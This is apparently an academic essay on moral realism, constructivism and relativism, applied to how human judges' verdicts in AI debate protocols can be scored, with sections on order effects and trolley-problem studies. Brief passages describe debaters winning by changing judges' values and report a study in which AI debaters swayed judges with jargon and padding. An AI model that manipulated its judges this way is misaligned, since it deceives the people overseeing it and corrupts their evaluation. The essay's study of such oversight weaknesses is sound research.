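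Agreement among judges is not suspicious in itself. If all ten judges object to eating endangered species but only five know that bluefin tuna is endangered, a good debate should lead all ten to object to eating it. Hopster expects people's values to overlap a great deal, because humans share an evolutionary history and many needs, institutions and beliefs. Nearly everyone accepts, for example, that there is a reason not to put a hand in a fire. Human values cover only a narrow range of what a creature could conceivably value.

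A constructivist who attributes a disagreement between judges to different values should have some evidence that their values differ. Without it, this explanation is as easy to abuse as the realist's appeal to an unseen mistake.

### Whose standpoint the question is about

Ruth and Omar were answering a question about themselves, but "May Ana break her promise?" is a question about Ana. If her standpoint determines the answer, neither of them should consult their own values.

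Street's definition makes the correct answer depend on Ana, because it tests a judgement about a person's reasons against that person's other judgements. According to Guardo, Street argues for this in her 2008 paper. Guardo compares her view with Jason Stanley's account of knowledge, on which whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake for that person, no matter who is discussing it. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, also reads Street as saying that an agent's reasons must be settled by the agent's own judgements.

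In a variation on the Rome example from *Applications in Metaethics*, A judges that B has conclusive reason to go to Rome, and flying is the only way to get there. A is then committed to judging that B has a reason to fly. But A's judgment doesn't give B a reason to fly, since B may not care about going to Rome.

Hopster at one point says that the truth of a normative judgement is relative to the standpoint of the agent who makes it, which could mean the judge of a debate. But the rest of the article shows that Hopster means the person whose reasons are in question. For example, when Louis, who wants to preserve the bluefin tuna, thinks that Laura has reason not to order it, he is right only if this follows from Laura's values.

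Street's 2010 definition refers to "the practical point of view" without specifying whose. Schwartz and Velasco examine this using Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann does have a reason to buy one. This can't follow from the standpoint of agents in general, because most agents don't care about counting grass. Street deals with the problem in a footnote about Ben, who collects stamps. We can derive from the nature of valuing in general only that if someone loves collecting stamps, they have reason to add to their collection. To conclude that Ben has this reason, we also need the fact that he loves collecting stamps.

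Schwartz and Velasco propose a repair that names the agent. "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if Ann's attitudes, taken as a whole, settle the question in favour of buying one. A speaker who says this is making a claim only about what Ann's attitudes entail, and takes no stand on the purchase. Ten judges who say what Ann ought to do are therefore making claims about the same set of attitudes, so their verdicts can be compared with one another.

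The table compares three ways of wording the question. The last column applies if ten judges split seven to three and each question has a definite answer.

| Question | Standpoint that determines the answer | Comparison classes | Fewest wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ana have most reason to keep her promise? | Ana's | One | 3 of 10 |
| Would I have most reason to keep it if I were in her situation? | Each judge's own | Up to ten | 0 of 10 |
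| Would everyone in her situation have most reason to keep it? | Everyone's | One | 3 of 10 |

The third question has a single answer because it is about all standpoints together. The answer is "no" if even one person's values support breaking the promise. Omar could correctly answer "no" to the second and third questions. Ruth could correctly answer "yes" to the second, but if she also answers "yes" to the third because she assumes everyone shares her values, she is wrong, since Omar's values support breaking the promise.

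For the first question, the debate about Ana lacks the evidence judges need. The debaters compared the strangers' discomfort with the friend's claim on her, but neither described what Ana values. They could have told the judges whether she had kept promises that were hard to keep, or how she felt when other people broke theirs. Without this evidence, judges are likely to assume that Ana's values resemble their own, so a split may reflect the judges' values even though the question is about Ana's.

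Critics have objected that nobody can judge another person's reasons if those reasons depend on values the judge may not share. Hopster replies that other people's values are hard to know, but not impossible. Laura's friends will know many of hers, and even a stranger who shares her upbringing and much of her factual knowledge can make a reasonable guess. Such judgements can be wrong, as can Laura's judgements about herself.

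The question "May Ana break her promise?" is ambiguous in another way, because "may" could refer to Ana's reasons or to whether other people would be justified in blaming her. Street's definition covers reasons, and Schwartz and Velasco deliberately defer discussing "right" and "wrong". A judge might conclude that Ana has most reason to break her promise and still have reason, given the judge's own values, to think less of her for it. If some judges answer the question about reasons and others answer the one about blame, they can give different answers without disagreeing.

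### Revealing values and changing them

When a debate changes a judge's verdict about her own reasons, it may have helped her see what follows from her values, or it may have changed those values. Debaters in training receive the same reward in both cases. A debater who cannot persuade Ruth given her current values might succeed by making her care less about promises.

Hopster acknowledges that people can change one another's standpoints, and thinks that moral arguments typically try to do this. Few people campaign to make others enjoy ice cream, but someone who thinks it is wrong to eat bluefin tuna usually wants others to agree. They might supply facts or invite the other person to take a different perspective. On Street's view, a judge who learns a fact discovers a reason she already had. Taking a new perspective is harder to classify, since the judge may discover something she cared about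 all along or start to care about something new.

An objection about hindsight shows why the difference matters. Hopster discusses a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who once thought he had reason to discriminate against Black people and now despises that attitude. The values he held then set the standard for his judgements then, so if nothing in them counted against his racism, his later self apparently cannot call the earlier judgement a mistake.

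Hopster gives the constructivist two replies. The first is that something in the man's earlier values may have counted against racism, and he only recognised it later. The second is that if nothing did, so that he would have stayed racist even with full information, coherence and imagination, it is peculiar for his later self to criticise him for missing a reason he could not have found. Many people will find the second reply hard to accept, because they think the man's racism was a mistake whatever else he valued. The first reply avoids this problem, but it works only if his earlier values did count against racism, and no argument can guarantee that.

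To score a judge's verdict, we have to choose between her values before the debate (V₀) and her values afterwards (V₁). If we score the verdict against c(V₁, F), a debater can make it correct by changing the judge's values to fit it, so a protocol full of manipulation could get a perfect score. Scoring against c(V₀, F) counts manipulation as error, but also any moral improvement that her old values did not already support. A debate that turned a committed racist against racism might then count as a failure. V₀ is still the more natural choice, because the constructivist's case for debate is that it helps judges find what already follows from their values.

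Street has discussed a person whose values change at a predictable time. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and schedules an agonising operation for one. In one version, his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday arrives, and he regrets the decision. Street observes that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war with each other. Similarly, if a judge adopted new values during a debate and lost them by the next morning, her verdict would reflect neither the values she started with nor those she holds when she has to live with the result.

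To look for signs of this, researchers could ask judges before the debate what they value and which facts would change their minds, then check whether the argument that persuaded them relied on something they had mentioned. They could also ask for the verdict again a week later. Neither check is conclusive, since people don't fully know their own values and may recognise one only when a debater names it.

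Street's rule about depth makes the two cases especially hard to tell apart. A vivid account of the night in the unheated hall might make Ruth feel more strongly about the strangers than about the promise. Because depth depends partly on strength, this could reverse the order of her values without her learning any new facts. But the account might also have helped her to imagine properly, for the first time, something that already mattered to her a great deal.

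### The coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard raises a well-known objection to Humean constructivism. He imagines a Caligula who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. This Caligula knows all the facts, has imagined the alternatives, and values nothing that conflicts with torture. A Humean constructivist has to say that Caligula's judgement is correct. Gibbard denies that Caligula has any such reason. According to Hopster, Michael Bratman finds it plausible that our ordinary thinking supports Gibbard.

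Street accepts the implication and, as Guardo notes, treats an ideally coherent Caligula as entirely possible in her 2009 and 2012 papers. In a passage Hopster quotes, she replies that if we imagine such a creature accurately, it will look more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being. The historical Caligula is a misleading guide to such a creature. He had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was reflective or well informed, so Hopster thinks he was probably wrong by his own standards.

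Hopster adds that intuitions about such an alien creature may be weak evidence, and that ordinary people may not share Gibbard's. In experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues in 2011, people tended to treat moral judgements as binding on members of their own culture but became more relativist about people from very different cultures and about beings from outer space. Nobody had tested the coherent Caligula directly. Such a test would show only how people think about morality, and people might be wrong about it.

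Street replies that a coherent Caligula would be rare, but if he existed, he would still be right about his reasons. In a debate about what Caligula has most reason to do, his standpoint determines the answer, so ten horrified judges who voted against torture would all be wrong. They would still have every reason to stop him, because whether they should intervene depends on their own values. A constructivist can condemn Caligula and fight him, but cannot say that he has overlooked a reason not to torture.

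If a human judge approves of cruelty, the constructivist can reasonably suspect a mistake, since most people have other values that conflict with that approval. A debater could appeal to the judge's affection for particular people, or to what he thinks about cruelty to himself. The suspicion weakens if he has considered all this carefully and still approves of cruelty. A realist would still call him wrong, while Street would have to allow that he might be right about his own reasons. Some critics see this view as ordinary relativism with the individual in place of the culture.

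### Standpoint-invariance

Hopster tries to recover some of the objectivity that the Caligula case seems to remove. A judgement is standpoint-invariant if it follows from many different evaluative standpoints. In the notation above, this means c(V, F) stays the same as V varies. On this view, the more diverse the standpoints that support a judgement, the more objective it is, but even a judgement that follows from every human standpoint depends on what people value.

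Invariance differs from agreement. Laura and Louis disagree about the tuna while Laura doesn't know the facts, but the judgement that people have reason not to order it may still follow from both their standpoints. Conversely, ten judges could agree because they all believed the same falsehood, even though their values supported different answers. Even when each verdict follows from the judge's values, unanimity among ten people with nearly identical values is weak evidence of invariance. Agreement among ten judges with very different values would be much better evidence, if the debate had not changed those values.

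Hopster does not offer a way to measure how diverse a set of standpoints is. Hopster also suggests that, in the most extreme cases, fully coherent agents with very bizarre values should not count as moral agents. That would keep Caligula from undermining the objectivity of the judgement that torture for fun is wrong. But anyone could make a judgement look invariant by excluding the people whose values don't support it, so we would need a reason to exclude them other than their disagreement with that judgement.

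On ordinary questions, a constructivist expects much the same pattern of verdicts as a realist, because the answers are standpoint-invariant. Almost any human standpoint will imply, for example, that Ana should not abandon her friend on the morning of the wedding just to stay in bed. If judges split on that question, at least some of them have probably misunderstood the case or their own values, even if each was answering only for herself. But Ruth's values and Omar's support different answers about the four strangers facing a night in an unheated hall, so a constructivist could expect the two to remain divided even after the best possible debate.

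## Moral relativism: correct answers that depend on a moral framework

On Street's view, Ruth and Omar can both be right about the promise because their values differ. A moral relativist might also conclude that both are right, but would start from the moral frameworks Ruth and Omar accept, which each of them may share with millions of other people. Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, describes a moral framework as a set of moral demands that determine what is right or wrong. He argues that an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework, just as two distant events in physics are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference.

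When ten judges vote on Ana's promise, the relevant framework could be Ana's, each judge's own, or the framework of whoever later assesses the verdicts. The choice of framework determines which judges can be wrong.

### Whose framework counts

Harman starts from the person who acts. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of an article he published in 1975, he imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and who has orders to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to do it, because "ought" implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him, and they don't. We can still call him a criminal, send the police after him and say that it is terrible that such things happen.

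Harman calls judgements about what someone ought to do, or would be wrong to do, "inner judgements". He analyses them as a relation between four things, Ought(A, D, C, M), where A is the agent, D a type of action, C the considerations in view and M the agent's motivating attitudes. This means roughly that, given M and C, the best reasons support A's doing D. For example, Ana ought to drive her friend if we consider only her promise, but she ought to fetch the people in the unheated hall if we consider only them. Any moral theory can accept that such judgements depend on C. Harman's relativism comes from M, which he takes to consist of intentions to keep to an agreement, usually unspoken, on the understanding that others intend to do the same.

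If the moral framework M is Ana's, ten judges who say what she ought to do are all making claims about her attitudes, so their verdicts can be compared with one another. If the judges split seven to three, at least three of them are wrong, as under moral realism.

In *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman allows an exception for a person who accepts more than one morality, as in the example of Antigone. Conflicting judgements about that person can both be true, each relative to a different morality. If Ana accepts both the code of a close circle of friends and that of a rescue service, the verdicts about her may fall into two classes, one for each code.

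He also thinks that people normally judge in relation to a morality they accept, and presuppose that the person they are judging accepts it too. A judge who learns that Ana does not share his morality should therefore stop judging her by it. The judge could still say what her own morality requires, but a ballot with only "yes" and "no" would not show that he had answered a different question.

James Dreier instead makes the correct answer depend on the speaker's framework. In *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990), he begins with internalism, the thesis that nobody can sincerely accept a moral judgement without having a motivating reason. He argues that relativism best explains this connection, because if "wrong" refers to the speaker's own moral outlook, people who call an act wrong will usually have some motive to avoid it. Dreier treats moral words, like "I" and "here", as functions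 from a context to a content. The rule for using a moral word stays the same, but what the word contributes to a sentence depends on the speaker's outlook. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* gives "January is a winter month" as one of its examples of sentences that need this sort of treatment, since someone in Oslo can truly assert it and someone in Sydney can truly deny it.

On Dreier's view, judges share a comparison class if their outlooks give the moral words in the question the same content. If the ten judges divide between two frameworks, a group must contain an error only if its own members disagree. But the organisers are speakers too, so "may" in their question could refer to their own framework. Every judge would then have to answer by that framework, much as a foreign lawyer can say whether a contract is valid in France, and all ten verdicts would be in one comparison class. To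 find out what each judge's framework permits, the organisers would have to ask, "By your own moral standards, may Ana break her promise?"

The philosopher John MacFarlane has developed a third kind of relativism, on which truth depends on the assessor. On this view, all the judges who vote yes in Ana's case make the same claim, whatever their outlooks, and that claim is true or false relative to the framework of the person assessing it. An assessor who adds up benefits may find the three no voters wrong, while one who puts personal obligations first may find the seven yes voters wrong. Each assessor has a single comparison class and counts at least three errors if their framework settles the question. Researchers evaluating the protocol are also assessors, so they would have to state their framework before reporting an error rate.

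Dreier's and MacFarlane's views also differ on verdicts a judge gave before adopting a new framework. Dreier holds that a verdict that was true when she gave it remains true, while MacFarlane holds that she should retract it if it is false by her new framework. MacFarlane's view would let a former Klan member call his earlier racist judgement false, which he could not do on Street's view if nothing in his old values counted against racism.

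### Moralities that no framework can rescue

Nothing so far limits what a framework may contain. A judge could accept one that lets people break promises whenever they feel like it, and vote that Ana may stay in bed and leave her friend stranded. Harman's 1975 argument leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others, but David Wong, another relativist, argues that some are inadequate.

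In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong denies that there is a single true morality. He thinks this is part of the best explanation of the most difficult moral disagreements, and he compares traditions that highly value relationships and community with traditions that emphasise individual autonomy and rights. Wong encountered this contrast growing up Chinese American in the Midwest, where his European American friends also had duties to their families but seemed to feel less burdened by them. Suppose Ana had promised to drive her brother instead of a friend. A judge from a home like Wong's might find the promise binding while a judge from a home like his friends' did not, and both could be right.

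Wong thinks more than one morality can be adequate, but not every morality is. He argues that moralities emerge from human culture to promote and regulate cooperation between people and to give each person's motives some coherence. A code that failed to meet these needs would not be an adequate morality, however sincerely people accepted it.

Human nature limits which moral codes can work. People rely on one another over long periods, and each has selfish motives as well as generous ones. They could hardly cooperate if a promise lapsed whenever the person who made it felt tired. So a judge who says that Ana may stay in bed is probably wrong whatever framework that judge holds, and all the verdicts on that question belong to one comparison class. In the case of the strangers in the hall, however, a morality that puts personal commitments first and one that puts the greater need first could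 both sustain cooperation, so Wong's limits may exclude neither answer.

The exact limits are harder to identify. The employees of Murder, Incorporated cooperate very well with each other. To exclude their code, a defender of Wong's approach has to count their victims among the people whose cooperation a morality should make possible, or show that the code fails in some other way. Moralities differ on whether outsiders count, so an answer that relied on one of them would beg the question. Wong applies his theory to disputes about abortion and female genital cutting, where it is far less obvious which practices the limits exclude than it is in the case of the lazy promiser.

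### Do the judges still disagree?

If Dreier is right, one judge can truly say that Ana may break her promise while another truly says that she may not. Critics object that the two judges would then not be disagreeing. Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, illustrate this objection with Kara in Australia, who says "It's raining here", and Tim in Boston, who says "It's not raining here". Kara and Tim do not disagree, and it would be odd for Tim to begin his reply with "No". But people who argue about abortion clearly seem to disagree.

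The philosopher R. M. Hare told a story about a missionary and a group of cannibals who apply the word "good" to different things. He inferred that they must mean the same thing by it, because they really are disagreeing. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) examines this kind of inference from genuine disagreement to shared meaning. If the inference is sound, it counts directly against Dreier's view that the content of a moral word varies with the speaker.

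Harman offers a partial answer. When two relativists argue about whether it is wrong to hurt animals, each assumes that both are speaking in relation to the same morality. They intend to disagree, and they do if the assumption is true. Otherwise they are talking past each other, and they should stop once they realise it. A debate could help two judges discover that they are judging Ana's promise in relation to different moralities. Their verdicts would still differ, but neither judge would have shown the other to be wrong.

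Another reply, which goes back to Charles Stevenson, is that people can disagree in attitude without disagreeing in belief. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* gives the example of Cato the Elder, who wanted an immediate campaign against Carthage while many senators wanted peace. They seem to have disagreed about what to do, whatever they believed. But if Ben likes vanilla ice cream and Jerry prefers another flavour, it is much less clear that they disagree. Judges of Ana's case are more like the senators, because Ana cannot both keep her promise and break it.

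This reply explains why judges with different frameworks argue, but it does not make any of them wrong. Cato and a senator may disagree without either holding a false belief, and two judges who differ only in attitude need not share a correct answer. MacFarlane goes further. On his theory, one judge denies exactly what the other asserts, so no assessor can count both verdicts as true.

### Faultless disagreement

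Philosophers call a disagreement faultless if neither side has made a mistake. Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary people recognise such disagreements about morality. They ran three experiments with participants recruited online, building on the 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues.

In the first, 248 people read about Dylan, who tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. One character says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." The character who defends Dylan comes from Jim's own culture in one version, belongs to an Amazonian tribe in another and is an extraterrestrial in the third. On a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement), some participants rated their agreement that at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and others rated their agreement that it was appropriate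 for Jim to say "No".

A second experiment, with 521 people, left out Jim's "No" and asked directly whether the two speakers disagreed. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who defends Dylan | First experiment: one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
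| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

As the speakers' backgrounds moved further apart, participants became less sure that one speaker had to be wrong, but they still saw a disagreement. In the first experiment, the gap between answers to the two questions was statistically significant only in the extraterrestrial version. In the larger second experiment, it was significant in all three versions.

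The third experiment, with 299 people, tested whether extraterrestrials simply make people reluctant to call anyone wrong. This time, the extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. Participants rated the statement that someone must be incorrect 5.2 on average, compared with 3.7 when the subject was Dylan. They found it appropriate for Jim to say "No" in both cases (5.6 and 5.1 on average). So their reluctance to say that someone must be incorrect about Dylan had something to do with morality.

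Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language should allow for disagreements in which nobody has to be wrong. They explain such disagreements as conflicts between proposals. Someone who asserts a sentence proposes that everyone in the conversation accept something, and two proposals can be incompatible even if neither sentence is false. This explanation suits a debate protocol because a verdict also determines which debater to reward. Developers who treat two opposite verdicts as true still have to decide which verdict to use in training the system.

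The averages support only a modest conclusion, because even with an extraterrestrial they stayed close to 4, the middle of the scale. Individual ratings varied widely, so some participants may have firmly rejected faultless disagreement while others accepted it. When both speakers came from the same culture, people leaned towards the view that one was wrong. This result is more relevant to a panel of judges recruited in one country, although a random stabbing is a much easier case than Ana's promise. Khoo and Knobe stress that they are studying what moral words mean to people, and that their argument does not require the participants' answers to be true.

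### Is Humean constructivism just relativism?

Greif (2025) argues in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that Street's theory is a form of individual relativism. Greif accepts that Street avoids speaker relativism, because she ties claims about Ana's reasons to Ana's standpoint, not the speaker's. But standpoints differ from person to person, so Greif argues that reasons, and therefore moral truths, are still relative to individuals.

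Some constructivists accept the label "relativist". Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a modified form of Street's theory and calls it "Humean or relativist". He argues that it can handle the coherent Caligula, especially if combined with non-indexical contextualism. On that view, people with different values make the same claim when they call an act wrong, as they do on MacFarlane's view, but the speaker's standards determine whether the claim is true.

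Greif's classification of Street as a relativist seems fair if a relativist is anyone who thinks that moral truth varies with the agent's values. But calling Street a relativist leaves out two differences that can change how we read a panel's verdicts.

A relativist can take the moral standard to belong to a group or to an individual. Suppose Ruth and Omar live in a community where nearly everyone accepts Ruth's strict rule about promises. A relativist who takes the community's norms as the standard judges both verdicts by them, so Omar is wrong to vote for breaking the promise. For Street, if the question is what each judge would have reason to do in Ana's place, Omar's verdict is correct because it follows from his own values.

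The other is about norms that people accept without having thought them through. Mina grew up with an even stricter rule, that only the friend could release Ana. She has never noticed that most of what she cares about counts against it. If the norms she accepts settle the matter, she should vote to keep the promise. Street would tell her to vote the other way, because the rule does not withstand scrutiny in light of her other values.

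Harman is closer to Street than a cultural relativist would be. He thinks a demand can apply to people who do not accept it, if only ignorance, confusion or a failure to reason something through keeps them from accepting it. He also does not think that accepting a demand automatically makes it rational to accept. He could therefore agree with Street about Mina's rule. But Harman, unlike Street, ties inner judgements to an agreement with others. A value that Mina shared with nobody could give her a reason on Street's theory, but it could not support a moral "ought" on Harman's.

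A shared standard also makes some mistakes easier to identify. Greif describes Alex, who values his long-term health and future projects more than the pleasure of smoking. Fully aware of this, he says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be acting against his values, or he may just have changed them, in which case he has made no mistake. Greif sees no way to decide between these using Street's theory. A judge who votes against her own stated values presents the same problem. But a community's norm about promises doesn't change because one member ignores it, so a relativist who appeals to that norm can say the judge got it wrong.

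### How finely to divide frameworks

Judging answers as correct relative to a moral framework is less useful the fewer people share that framework. In the extreme case, each judge has a private framework that changes with every verdict, so no judge can be wrong.

If a class has yes and no verdicts numbering a and b, the fewest possible errors is min(a, b), the size of the minority. If we divide it into one class with a₁ and b₁ and another with a₂ and b₂, the new minimum is min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂). This sum cannot exceed a₁ + a₂ = a or b₁ + b₂ = b, so dividing a class can lower the minimum but never raise it. Anyone who draws the boundaries after seeing the votes can reduce it to zero by assigning the yes voters to one framework and the no voters to another.

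Very large frameworks cause the opposite problem. If a slaveholding society's framework consists of the majority's norms, an abolitionist who lives there is wrong by definition. A relativist who wants to allow that reformers can be right has to recognise the frameworks of smaller groups or, as Harman does, appeal to what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned more carefully.

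Harman and Wong give relativists a reason not to divide moral frameworks ever more finely. For Harman, an agreement exists only if several people intend to keep to it on the understanding that the others will too. For Wong, a morality has to regulate cooperation and make a person's motives more coherent. Rules that changed with every decision could do neither, because nobody could rely on them. On either account, a set of rules that fits a single vote on Ana's promise and has no other role in anyone's life is not a moral framework.

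Neither account gives an exact size for a group that shares a morality. Harman believes that people can differ in their most basic moral demands even within American society, and gives the example of professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. A profession, a congregation or a large family might also have a morality of its own.

To show that such a group exists, a relativist needs evidence from outside the disputed vote. There would be good reason to think that the three judges who say Ana must keep her promise share a framework if they also keep inconvenient promises themselves, feel guilty when they break one and expect the same of each other. But if they differ from the other seven only in their verdicts about Ana, saying that they have a different framework merely redescribes the split. When judges who share a framework by this test still vote differently on the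 same question, a speaker relativist has to accept that at least one of them is wrong, unless the framework leaves the question open.

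## When the order of arguments changes the verdict

Constructivists or relativists must show that two judges' values or frameworks support the same answer before they can say that the judges cannot both be right about Ana's promise. It is easier to compare a judge with herself. Suppose Nadia reads the case for breaking the promise, then the case for keeping it, and votes yes, but would have voted no if she had read them in the opposite order.

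### Why the order should not matter

Swapping the speeches doesn't change how warm the hall is, how much the friend depends on Ana, the question being debated, or the values Nadia starts with. If realism is true, the facts F settle the correct answer, so it is the same in both orders. If constructivism is true and the question is what Nadia would have most reason to do in Ana's place, the answer is c(V₀, F), where V₀ is the values Nadia held before the debate. Neither V₀ nor F includes the order of the speeches. If relativism is true, the answer depends on a moral framework, which may be Ana's, Nadia's or that of whoever assesses the verdicts, but that framework doesn't depend on which speech Nadia reads first either.

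So if the question has a definite answer, all three views imply that one of Nadia's verdicts is wrong, though we don't know which.

People can't judge the same debate twice with a fresh mind, so researchers usually show each order to a different group. If they assign people at random, they can still estimate a minimum error rate. Suppose 70% vote yes when the case for yes comes first, and 45% when it comes last. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 25% of people must be like Nadia and vote differently depending on the order. Each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, so the average error rate across both orders is at least 12.5%. In general, if the shares voting yes are p₁ and p₂, the minimum is |p₁ − p₂|/2. Unlike the minimum for a split between judges, this one holds even if the correct answer varies from judge to judge because their values differ.

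### Swapping speeches and swapping speakers

If either debater saw the other's speech before writing her own, researchers can test the effect of order only by rerunning the debate with the other side opening, which changes what the debaters say. A debater arguing against breaking the promise might begin with the friend's claim on Ana if she speaks first, but spend her whole speech answering the point about the cold hall if she speaks second. The correct answer still depends on Ana's situation and the relevant values, so a changed verdict still means that one of the two debates produced an error. The judge may not be at fault, because one debater may have argued worse from one position, or one transcript may have left out a fact that mattered. The advantage that Carro and colleagues found for second speakers in 2025 could come from the judges or from the debates themselves.

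Stories can differ too, which makes the largest order effect reported for human judges of AI debates harder to interpret. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They took turns describing the case, making their accusations and replying to each other. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive trick such as jargon or padding. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct debater spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second.

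However, there were only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order the same in every debate about a given story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two. The 63% and the 41% therefore come from different stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in the first pair. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test counted participants, so we cannot tell from it whether the difference would reappear with four other stories.

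The same figures show that judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time in one pair of stories and 59% in the other. If speaking order explains this, it mattered far more than whether the accusation was true. But the innocent suspects in the second pair may well have looked guiltier than the culprits, because Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspects whom readers of the stories found most suspicious. The same doubt applies to their finding that debaters who used a trick won 67% of the time when they spoke first and 50% when they spoke second. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run every story in both orders.

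### How a rational judge combines two speeches

Probability theory gives Nadia no reason to put extra weight on the last speech because it is fresher, or on her first impression. Suppose she begins with even odds, 1 to 1, that yes is correct. The case for yes has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning she would be three times as likely to find an argument this good if yes were correct as if no were. The case for no has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. To update, she multiplies her odds by each ratio in turn.

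| Order | Odds after the first speech | Odds after both speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |
| No, then yes | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

Halfway through, her confidence in yes is 75% in one order and 33% in the other. By the end it is 60% in both, and she votes yes.

If both speeches rely on the same claim about the buses, she will learn less from the second one she reads than she would have from that speech alone. The order still makes no difference, because the two updates together multiply her starting odds by P(A and B | yes) / P(A and B | no), where A and B are the two speeches, and this ratio is the same whichever she reads first.

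A small lapse of attention can break this rule. Suppose Nadia is tired by the second speech and gives it half its proper weight by using the square root of its likelihood ratio. If the case for yes comes first, she ends with odds of 3 × √(1/2), or about 2.1, and votes yes. If it comes second, she ends with odds of 1/2 × √3, or about 0.87, and votes no.

If the case for yes had been much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of 12, the same lapse would have left her with odds of 8.5 or 1.7, and she would have voted yes in either order. So a judge who passes a reordering test on easy questions may still fail it on close ones.

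Judges who update by the rules can also show an order effect if answering a question teaches them something about their own beliefs. De Barros (2021) treats each question as a small experiment in which people reflect on what they think, and the resulting Bayesian model produces order effects. This might happen in a debate if judges have to give a provisional verdict after each speech. Researchers who use provisional verdicts to see whether judges are converging should therefore also run some debates without them.

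### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Some order effects may be a sign of learning. The best-known evidence of order effects in moral judgement comes from a study in which people judged a series of cases and did not hear a debate, and it is disputed whether effects of this kind reflect learning.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the action in two versions of the trolley problem, shown in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Half the participants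 saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim.

Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on either side of the neutral point of 4. Only 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

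The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other academics'. Half of all participants were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or who said they already had a stable opinion about it. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed these findings.

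Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that such results are a poor reason to distrust people's moral judgements. They distinguish ordering effects, in which people's judgements differ even after everyone has seen the same material, from updating effects, in which judgements differ because people have seen different material by the time they answer. Someone who rates Switch after Push has considered one more case than someone who rates it first, and Push may have drawn her attention to something that also matters in Switch. Horne and Livengood conclude that an updating effect is not in itself evidence of unreliability, though they don't claim that updating effects are always reasonable.

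This defence does not apply to Nadia. She votes after reading both speeches, so she has the same material in either order, and her change of verdict is a genuine ordering effect. The defence could apply to a judge who gives provisional verdicts, or to one who learns from earlier debates in a long series.

Horne and Livengood think the evidence for genuine ordering effects in philosophical judgements is weak. One of the few relevant measures comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who asked participants about the doctrine of double effect after they had rated both cases. The doctrine says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of earlier cases influenced which principles philosophers endorsed. Their 2015 paper reports that 62% had endorsed the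 doctrine in one order and 46% in the other. When they asked again in the 2015 study, the figures for philosophers were 59% and 62%, which is no detectable difference. They warn that too few participants matched the original conditions for a direct comparison.

Horne and Livengood also argue that if genuine ordering effects made a way of forming judgements unreliable, we would have to distrust deliberation, testimony, memory and perception as well. That would be a serious objection to anyone who dismissed a judge over a single changed verdict. But one of Nadia's two verdicts could still be wrong. We rely on memory even though people misremember things in ways that depend on order, and we accept that those memories are mistaken.

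### When the sequence is part of the evidence

Rational people may still reach different conclusions if order changes what the evidence is. Horne and Livengood discuss this possibility using the example of a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. The child may have two pieces of evidence, a laugh and a scowl, or a single piece, a laugh that turns into a scowl. If it is a single piece, a scowl that turns into a laugh would be different evidence.

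In live debates, the order of arguments is often evidence. If the debater arguing yes admits only under pressure that the friend will be badly hurt, the admission may show that she had no answer to the point. The same sentence in her opening speech would not show this. But if the debaters write independent statements and a coin toss decides which one Nadia reads first, the order gives her no evidence about Ana's promise.

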